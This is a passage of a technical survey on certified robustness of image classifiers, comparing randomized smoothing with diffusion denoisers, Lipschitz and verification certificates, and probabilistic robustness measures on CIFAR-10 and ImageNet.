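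*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies a similar idea to CLIP's vectors. It combines a denoiser with a second module, a mapper, and together they raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 6.6% to 50.0%.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used an off-the-shelf diffusion model instead. The method finds the time $t$ at which the model's noise level $\sigma_t$ equals $\sigma$, multiplies the noisy copy by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and denoises it from time $t$. The smoothing noise replaces DiffPure's forward process.

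They denoised each copy in a single step. The usual process, which takes many steps and adds fresh noise at each one, often invented details at $\sigma = 1$ that changed what the picture showed, which they call hallucination. The number of steps doesn't fully explain the problem, since a sampler that takes 18 steps without adding noise raised a WideResNet's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images at $\sigma = 1$ from 35.8% to 53.8%, though it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy.

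Diffusion models also benefit from training on many noise levels. When Carlini and colleagues trained one only on noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, a classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of the images it denoised at that level, compared with 72.3% for a model trained on the standard range of noise levels.

Some of the improvement over earlier work comes from better classifiers. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 63.0% with a vision transformer pre-trained on a large version of ImageNet, but 55.7% with a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Fine-tuning the WideResNet on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%, but only operators who can retrain their classifier can do this.

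Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, used a diffusion model to label noisy images directly, without a separate classifier. They report certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of over 80% at radius 0.25 and over 70% at 0.5, without extra training data. The method replaces an operator's classifier, so it can't protect an existing one.

### DensePure's vote within a vote

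DensePure, by Xiao and colleagues, kept the random many-step process. To certify an input, it denoises each noisy copy 40 times, using ten steps each time, and counts the most common label among the results as that copy's single vote. The certificate comes from Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which allows a random classifier, and does not depend on DensePure's own theorem about convex regions.

Suppose 90% of an image's noisy copies get the right label in 80% of draws, and the other 10% get it in 30% of draws. Without the inner vote, $p_A$ is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, and the radius is 0.67σ. The inner vote gives the right label to nearly all copies in the first group and the wrong label to nearly all in the second, which raises $p_A$ to about 0.90 and the radius to 1.28σ.

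On a difficult image, where most copies favour a wrong label, the inner vote strengthens the error. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, saw both effects when they tested DensePure on 250 ImageNet photographs at $\sigma = 1.5$. Using five inner votes instead of one raised the share of images with a correct certified label, at any radius, from 40.0% to 45.6%, but lowered clean accuracy from 58.0% to 55.2%.

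### When denoised images don't look natural

A fixed classifier learned from natural photographs, but in this system it receives denoised ones. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, wrote the difference as

$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma\,(\epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise added, scaled to unit variance, and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the diffusion model's estimate of it. Any error in the estimate ends up in the picture, multiplied by $\sigma$. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised versions grew steadily with the noise.

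Their remedy is a form of adversarial training applied to the noise. For each training image, the program draws random noise, adjusts it with a gradient step to make the denoised image harder to classify, and trains the classifier on that denoised image. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, this gave 46.6% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, compared with 42.8% for fine-tuning on ordinary denoised images and 23.0% without fine-tuning.

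*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) takes almost the opposite approach. It uses the classifier's confidence to identify hallucinated images and leaves them out of training, since a picture of a frog that the denoiser has turned into a cat shouldn't be labeled "frog". Hedayatnia and colleagues' search for the hardest images could produce such pictures, but their results suggest that any harm is smaller than the benefit, at least at larger radii. At a radius of 0.25, their method did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

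Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, avoid the mismatch by training one network to denoise and classify in a single pass. The network first learns to give similar internal representations to versions of a picture with slightly different amounts of noise, then learns to predict labels. On ImageNet, it beat Carlini and colleagues' method by 5.3 points on average, and by up to 11.6 at larger radii, with about 1/85 of the computation. Like both fine-tuning methods, it does not keep the classifier fixed.

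### Adapting to the input without losing the proof

Some purifiers described earlier steer the denoising towards the input or choose the noise level for each image. Neither technique automatically provides a certificate, because an attacker who changes the input can also change how the defence behaves.

Shpilevskiy and colleagues certify a steered process by limiting how much it can learn about the input. Denoising starts from pure noise, and at each step the program pulls the picture towards the input and then adds noise. Each step is therefore a noisy look at the input. Looks with noise levels $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ together reveal as much as one look with noise $\sigma$, where

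$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Four noisy copies of an input at noise level 1.0 give as much information about it as one copy at 0.5. The program stops reading noisy copies once it has used up its budget, so Cohen and colleagues' radius formula still holds. The theory comes from differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about a single person's data.

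The gains so far are small. At $\sigma = 2$, the method certified the correct label for 32.0% of the 250 photographs, compared with 31.2% for DensePure, a difference of two photographs. At $\sigma = 1$, Carlini and colleagues' simpler method did slightly better than both.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose a noise level for each image. They prove that the usual certificate remains valid if the noise level is constant throughout the certified ball. To guarantee this, a separate smoothed classifier picks the level from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and its choice is also certified. If the noise level is certified to a radius of 0.9 and the label to 0.6, the final radius is the smaller of the two, 0.6. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image this way took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

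The method compromises between noise levels, and a fixed level can still be better at a given radius. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. At the same radii, a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 gave 64.4% and 0%, while a fixed $\sigma$ of 1.0 gave 47.8% and 24.0%. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier, but the fixed-noise results came from one that was not fine-tuned.

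### The highest certified accuracies

The next two tables give certified accuracies in percent at stated ℓ2 radii. "Fixed" means that the method leaves the classifier's weights unchanged.

| CIFAR-10 | Classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Trained on noise | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 |
| Salman and colleagues, 2020 | Fixed | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Fixed | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
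| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Fine-tuned | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2022 | Fixed | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Diffusion model | over 80 | over 70 | – | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Fine-tuned | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

| ImageNet | Classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Trained on noise | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
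| Salman and colleagues, 2020 | Fixed | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Fixed | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2022 | Fixed | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Fine-tuned | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues have the highest figures at the two smaller radii, and Hedayatnia and colleagues have the highest at the two larger ones. Among methods that don't require retraining the classifier, DensePure has the highest ImageNet figures at every radius.

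Differences of a few points mean little here. When Xiao and colleagues reran Carlini and colleagues' method with a fixed classifier, they got 56.2% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, compared with 63.0% in the original paper. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, they got 59.8%, compared with 54.3% in the original. DensePure's lead on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 is therefore 8.4 points over the rerun but 1.6 points over the original result.

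Hedayatnia and colleagues claim a new record on ImageNet, but they compared their method there only with the one from Carlini and colleagues. DensePure does better than their method at three of the five radii. Their figures also come from 100 photographs, so the margin of error is about 9 points.

### Larger radii and lower accuracy

Most rows of these tables combine results from systems with different noise levels, because researchers usually pick the best level for each radius. The following figures from Carlini and colleagues are for one ImageNet system at a fixed noise level.

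| Noise σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros occur because the certified radius cannot exceed 3.2σ with 10,000 copies. Without smoothing, the same classifier is 88.6% accurate on clean images, so getting any certificates at radius 2.0 lowers clean accuracy by almost 29 points.

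### Limits of the ℓ2 norm

Gaussian noise suits ℓ2 perturbations, but its certificates are weak for other norms. An ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 1.74 to contain every CIFAR-10 perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned system has a certified accuracy of only 8.8% at radius 1.75. A certificate of radius 0.5 guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes of only 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.33/255 on a 224 × 224 photograph.

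Other norms suit other kinds of noise, and for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, researchers use Laplace or uniform noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. It achieves this, and runs nearly ten times faster, by calculating the effect of the noise on a locally linear version of the network instead of counting votes. The standard proof requires a true lower bound on $p_A$, so the radius may not be safe if the linear version gives too high a value.

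### The computing bill

Cohen and colleagues' system takes 110 seconds to certify one photograph, so certifying the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set would take about 1,500 hours on one graphics card. Denoising adds to this time. DensePure runs the diffusion model 400 times for each noisy copy, and Lei and colleagues report that it took 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet photograph.

*RRISE* (2026) replaces most of this work with a learned estimate of the radius. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, instead approve or reject each prediction with a test that takes little compute and needs no trained estimator. The test could be as simple as checking whether the classifier's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on a sample of ordinary images so that at most 5% of the time, on average over future images,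 the test approves a label that an attack has changed.

On ImageNet at radius 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of predictions, using 50 model runs to choose each label and another 1,950 to certify it. With the same 50 runs to choose the label, 56.1% of predictions passed the single-run test. Running the full certificate only on images that failed the test raised the share to 72.4%, with 829 runs on average.

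This saving is possible because the guarantee is weaker. An ordinary certificate holds for the individual image, apart from the stated chance of a sampling error, while the 5% limit on wrong approvals is an average across images. As Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge, the limit isn't guaranteed to hold for each class or group of images. Most of the wrong approvals could involve one type of image, which an attacker would have reason to look for.

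## What each kind of guarantee promises

A claim that a classifier is robust may be based on PAR's theorems, a PR estimate, a smoothing certificate or a deterministic certificate, which needs no random sampling. The table gives the exact statement behind each. In the last row, the margin $m$ is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, and $K$ is a Lipschitz constant, so moving the input by a distance $t$ changes the vector of scores by at most $Kt$.

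| Guarantee | Statement |
|---|---|
| PAR, Theorem 1 | If the purifier always returns the clean image, then $L_{\text{PAR}} = \mathbb{E}[L(\theta, x, y)]$. |
| PAR, Theorem 2 | If the purifier's outputs stay in the ball around $x$, then $L_{\text{PAR}} \ge \mathbb{E}[L(\theta, x+\beta_0, y)]$. |
| PR estimate | If none of $N$ random perturbations causes an error, then $\Pr_{\delta \sim p}[f(x+\delta) \ne y] < 3/N$, with 95% confidence. |
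| Smoothing certificate | $g(x+\delta) = g(x)$ for every $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, with 99.9% confidence. |
| Lipschitz certificate | $f(x+\delta) = f(x)$ for every $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < m/(\sqrt{2}\,K)$. |

PAR's Theorem 2 is a lower bound on a loss, so it limits how well a purifier can do, but protection requires a limit on how badly it can do. Theorem 1 gives such a limit only for a purifier that restores every image exactly, which no trained purifier does. The other statements apply to the system that the operator runs.

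| Guarantee | What is random | Perturbations covered | What the operator must assume | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR's theorems | The purifier's output and the training perturbations | The whole ball, for an ideal purifier | The purifier reaches the ideal map | Attack the trained purifier, which the theorems don't cover |
| PR estimate | The perturbation | Most draws from $p$ | $p$ matches the real disturbances | Pick one of the rare perturbations that cause errors |
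| Smoothing certificate | The noise that the defender adds | All, up to the radius | The attacker can't predict the noise | Exceed the radius, rotate the image or force the system to abstain |
| Deterministic certificate | Nothing | All, up to the radius | The bound is valid and rounding errors are harmless | Exceed the radius or rotate the image |

The low-compute certificates by Zargarbashi and colleagues fall between a PR estimate and a smoothing certificate. Their 5% limit on wrong approvals is an average over both future images and the possible samples used to set the threshold, so the true rate can exceed 5% with an unlucky sample. The sample must resemble the clean images the system will receive and can't come from the classifier's training set.

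### A linear classifier under each measure

Suppose a classifier separates frogs from trucks with a flat boundary, and a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.25 from it. An attacker can change the photograph by up to the usual ℓ2 limit of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so the boundary is halfway between the photograph and the edge of the ball of inputs the attacker can reach.

The photograph fails the worst-case test. A linear classifier's gradient points straight at the boundary from any input, so an attacker can cross the boundary with a single step slightly longer than 0.25.

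PR under uniform draws from the ball is almost exactly 1. The perturbations that cross the boundary form a cap of the ball, and this cap fits inside a smaller ball of radius $\varepsilon\sqrt{1 - 1/4}$. Its share of the volume is therefore at most

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{3072/2} < e^{-3072/8} = e^{-384} \approx 10^{-167}.$$

No amount of plain sampling would find such a failure. Multi-level splitting would also give an estimate of zero if it stopped at $e^{-250}$, the threshold Webb and colleagues used in one experiment.

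With Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.25$, a noisy copy crosses the boundary 16% of the time, so $p_A = \Phi(0.25/0.25) = 0.841$ and smoothing gives a radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.841) = 0.25$, the exact distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues proved that the radius is exact for every linear classifier at any noise level. Estimating $p_A$ from 100,000 copies reduces the certified radius slightly, to about 0.246. The loss is larger if the noise is too weak. At $\sigma = 0.05$ practically every copy is classified as "frog", and 100,000 unanimous predictions certify a radius of only 3.8σ, or 0.19.

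Both PR and smoothing count labels under random noise, but smoothing uses much more noise. A uniform draw from the ball moves the image only about 0.009 towards or away from the boundary, so the boundary is 28 standard deviations away. Smoothing noise moves the image about 0.25 along the same line and has a total length of 14, so the noisy image lands far outside the ball. With Gaussian noise of typical length 0.5, 100,000 unanimous votes would certify a radius of just 0.034, which is roughly how much worst-case protection a perfect score in a PR test of this size can support.

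The Lipschitz certificate is also exact. Let $s$ be the distance to the boundary, and let the two scores be $s$ and $-s$. The margin is 0.5 and $K = \sqrt{2}$, so the radius is $0.5/(\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}) = 0.25$.

PAR's theorems give no number for this photograph. The ideal output under Theorem 2 is the photograph moved 0.5 away from the boundary, but a purifier that sees only the attacked image may not be able to produce it. To get a number for PAR, the operator would have to attack a particular purifier and count how often its outputs get the right label.

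### Certificates without sampling

For a deep network, the Lipschitz constant is harder to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but it is usually much larger than the true constant. If each of ten layers can stretch a change by a factor of 3, the product is 59,049, and even a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of only about 0.0001.

Brau and colleagues describe networks that avoid this problem by design. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too, and training increases the margins. Certifying an input takes one run of the network, while smoothing typically needs 100,000. The restriction limits the choice of architecture, though. Standard attention layers, which most large models use, don't satisfy a Lipschitz condition everywhere.

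Formal verification turns an existing network and the perturbation ball into a system of constraints, then searches for a perturbation that changes the label. A complete verifier always finds one if one exists, but this exact search is infeasible for large networks. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that worked beyond about 100,000 units (artificial neurons).

Faster verifiers work layer by layer, calculating a range that must contain each unit's output, but these ranges are often too wide. Suppose a unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and a later layer subtracts it from itself. The true result is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the two terms as independent. This extra width builds up through a deep network until the verifier can no longer prove anything.

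Even a proof of this kind depends on the computer's arithmetic. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, cite a benchmark aimed at rounding errors, on which verification tools gave wrong verdicts 3% of the time. In the 2025 verification competition, the same verifier could give different results on different hardware.

### Certified wrong answers

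An attacker who uses the whole limit of 0.5 moves the frog photograph 0.25 past the boundary. The attacked image has a certificate of radius 0.25 for the label "truck", as large as the clean image's certificate for "frog". An operator therefore can't tell from a certificate's size whether the image is clean or attacked.

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of label, and that change may be from wrong to right. Papers often describe it instead as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this difference central to their argument that certificates don't yet provide security. Their extreme example is a classifier that gives every image the same label with probability 0.75. Smoothing certifies all its answers with a radius of 0.67σ, although most of them are wrong.

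They conclude that an operator can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. This goes too far if the operator knows the attacker's limit. If that limit is 0.5, a received image with a certificate of at least 0.5 has the same label as its clean original, and the operator can reject everything else, including both versions of the frog. The weakness is that nothing forces an attacker to stay within the limit.

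Certificates can even help an attacker, because published radii reveal which distances are too short to be worth trying. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### Certified robustness and the random seed

Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images. All ten reached about 99.4% accuracy. They then ran a leading verifier on the same 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment on pictures of the Martian surface that may show frost.

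| Data | ℓ∞ limit | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Mean share of images certified (%) | Standard deviation of that share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 0.057 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 0.057 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 0.057 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 0.198 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 0.198 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

Networks that perform similarly on clean images can differ greatly in how many images a verifier can certify. Picking the seed that does best on one set of images only sometimes helps. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves, the networks' scores on the two halves correlated at 0.97 or higher on MNIST, but as low as 0.31 on the Mars pictures.

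They compare these spreads with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, the largest of which was 9.85 points. None of the papers gave confidence intervals. The comparison only partly undermines those gains, because the ten networks had ordinary training, while most methods in this area train for certification. The MNIST limits are also tiny and lie where the certified share falls from 82% to 22%, so a small difference between networks has a large effect. The verifier may also have run out of time on some robust images. Still, a lead of two or three points from a single training run is weak evidence, and several of the leads in certified accuracy among smoothing methods are that size.

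### Certifying PR

A PR estimate can also come with a proof. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, surveys the methods. PROVEN, from 2019, first finds two linear functions that enclose the network's output over the whole ball. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random terms strays from its average. For the linear classifier above, with independent noise of up to $c = 8/255$ on every number, this gives

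$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{0.25^2}{2c^2}\right) \approx 2 \times 10^{-14},$$

without a single random draw. For a deep network, the result is only as good as the linear functions, which have the same tendency to become too loose as a verifier's ranges.

*PRoA* (2022) treats the network as a black box and relies on sampling, so it can handle large networks and changes such as rotations. It keeps sampling until the bound is tight enough. An ordinary confidence bound isn't valid when the results determine when sampling stops, so *PRoA* uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality that holds at every sample size at once. Hoeffding bounds are valid but loose when failures are rare. After 10,000 draws without a failure, the ordinary Hoeffding bound gives a failure probability of at most 1.2% with 95% confidence, while an exact binomial calculation gives 0.03%.

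In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) object that certified PR nests one probability inside another. A typical result might be that 90% of images pass a test for having, with 95% confidence, a failure probability below 1%. The tester has to choose and justify both the confidence level and the 1% threshold. They propose "tower robustness", which is based on exact hypothesis tests and named after the tower law of probability, by which averaging over perturbations for each image and then over images gives the same result as averaging once over random image-perturbation pairs.

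Zhao calls that single average total statistical robustness. It is easy to estimate, since one random perturbation for each of many images is enough. But it doesn't show how the failures are distributed across images. An average failure rate of 1% may mean that every image fails on 1% of perturbations, or that one image in a hundred always fails. In the second case, an operator could look for those images and deal with them separately.

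Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify language models against random changes to a prompt, such as typos or a different layout. They found that such changes often shift a model's average score for an answer, and that subtracting a constant from the score can undo some of the damage without retraining. One of their certificates limits the change in a score to

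$$C + \sqrt{Vm/\varphi},$$

where $C$ is the largest average shift, $V$ bounds the variance, $m$ is the number of prompts and $\varphi$ is the allowed probability of failure. For 100 prompts and a 5% failure probability, the second term is 45 standard deviations, so few real prompts are likely to have a large enough margin. Another version, for parts of the model with Lipschitz constant $\gamma$ and noise of at most $c$ in each of $n$ inputs, has $c\gamma\sqrt{2n\ln(2m/\varphi)}$ as its second term. If distances are Euclidean, no such noise can change the score by more than $c\gamma\sqrt{n}$, so this certificate is weaker than the worst-case bound.

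### A proposed upper limit on PR

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, asked how many images any classifier could label correctly while also keeping that label on all but a fraction $\kappa$ of perturbations. Their answer is that this share can't exceed the best possible worst-case robust accuracy at a much smaller radius. For uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball in $n$ dimensions, the smaller radius is

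$$\varepsilon\,\big(1-(2\kappa)^{1/n}\big).$$

To see why, suppose a classifier passes the test on a frog and on a truck whose pixel values differ by at most $s$. The balls around the two images share at least a fraction $(1 - s/2\varepsilon)^n$ of their volume. The classifier's label at each shared point is wrong for at least one of the two images, and passing means that at most a fraction $\kappa$ of each ball is mislabelled. The shared fraction is therefore at most $2\kappa$, which makes $s$ at least twice the smaller radius. A second classifier can then give each passing image's label to every point within the smaller radius of that image. The neighbourhoods of images from different classes don't overlap, so the second classifier has worst-case robustness at every image that passed.

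Zhang and Sun make the stronger claim that the best classifier for PR is robust within the smaller radius. This can't be true in general. A classifier can mislabel a thin region right next to a photograph and still pass the PR test, because the region takes up less than a fraction $\kappa$ of the ball. The upper limit still holds, since it depends only on the second classifier.

For photographs, the limit is hardly a restriction. With $n = 3072$, $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 2/255$, the smaller radius is about a thousandth of one step on the 0–255 scale. Robustness to changes that small barely reduces accuracy, which leaves the Bayes error, the error no classifier can avoid because some images could have more than one label.

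Zhang and Sun estimated the limit on CIFAR-10 and found that a network trained with CVaR, at 90.6%, was within 0.2 points of it. Their estimate for worst-case robustness was more than 27 points lower. But a limit of about 91% seems too low. The best undefended classifier is 99.5% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, so for that limit to hold, noise of at most two steps would have to make it fail the test on about one image in twelve. The limit would come out too low if the estimate of the Bayes error overstated how ambiguous the images are.

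### Random faults and deliberate attackers

The objection to worst-case measures is that a few very rare perturbations can determine the result. Robey and colleagues argue that these rare events cause most of the accuracy loss in adversarial training. They point to control theory and operations research, where engineers have long designed systems to meet their requirements with high probability. Zhao adds that safety standards set acceptable failure rates above zero. For a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, the relevant figure is the probability that it fails when needed. By that standard, it would be absurd to reject the linear classifier over a failure with a probability of $10^{-167}$.

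That probability is irrelevant against an attacker, because attackers don't draw perturbations at random. They also don't need to see inside the model. If the linear classifier returns its scores, an attacker can change each of the 3,072 numbers in turn and measure the effect. After 3,073 queries, the attacker knows the exact direction to the boundary and can fool the classifier with the next image.

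Making a probabilistic measure stricter doesn't close this gap in practice. Robey and colleagues discuss an objective that runs from the average loss to the worst case as a parameter $t$ grows:

$$\frac{1}{t}\,\ln \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[e^{t L(\theta, x+\delta, y)}\big].$$

If the loss is about 5 beyond the linear classifier's boundary and near zero elsewhere, the failures have no noticeable effect until $5t$ approaches 384, when $t$ is about 77. Robey and colleagues report that the gradients become unstable when $t$ is large. The models they trained with CVaR had the same gap, with high robustness to random perturbations but almost no accuracy under PGD.

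PR is a suitable measure for random faults only if it uses the right distribution. Suppose the linear classifier decides by overall brightness. Raising every number in the frog photograph by 0.0045, just over one step out of 255, would move it 0.25 in ℓ2 distance and across the boundary. Uniform noise from the ball would almost never do this, but a passing cloud often would. An operator worried about lighting should measure PR over realistic changes in lighting, because the figure of $10^{-167}$ would make the classifier seem much safer than it is.

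Worst-case certificates can be useful even without an attacker, because if a certificate covers the ball and the label is correct, PR is 1 for every distribution inside the ball, including those the operator didn't consider. For operators who can't get such a certificate, Wang and colleagues offer the lowest PR over a set of plausible distributions as a compromise.

A PR figure for single images is also only a first step towards a claim about safety. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, which may have backup sensors or a person who can intervene. The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of uses. If a camera classifies a million images a year and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, that chance is 63% over the year. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after the classifier makes a mistake.
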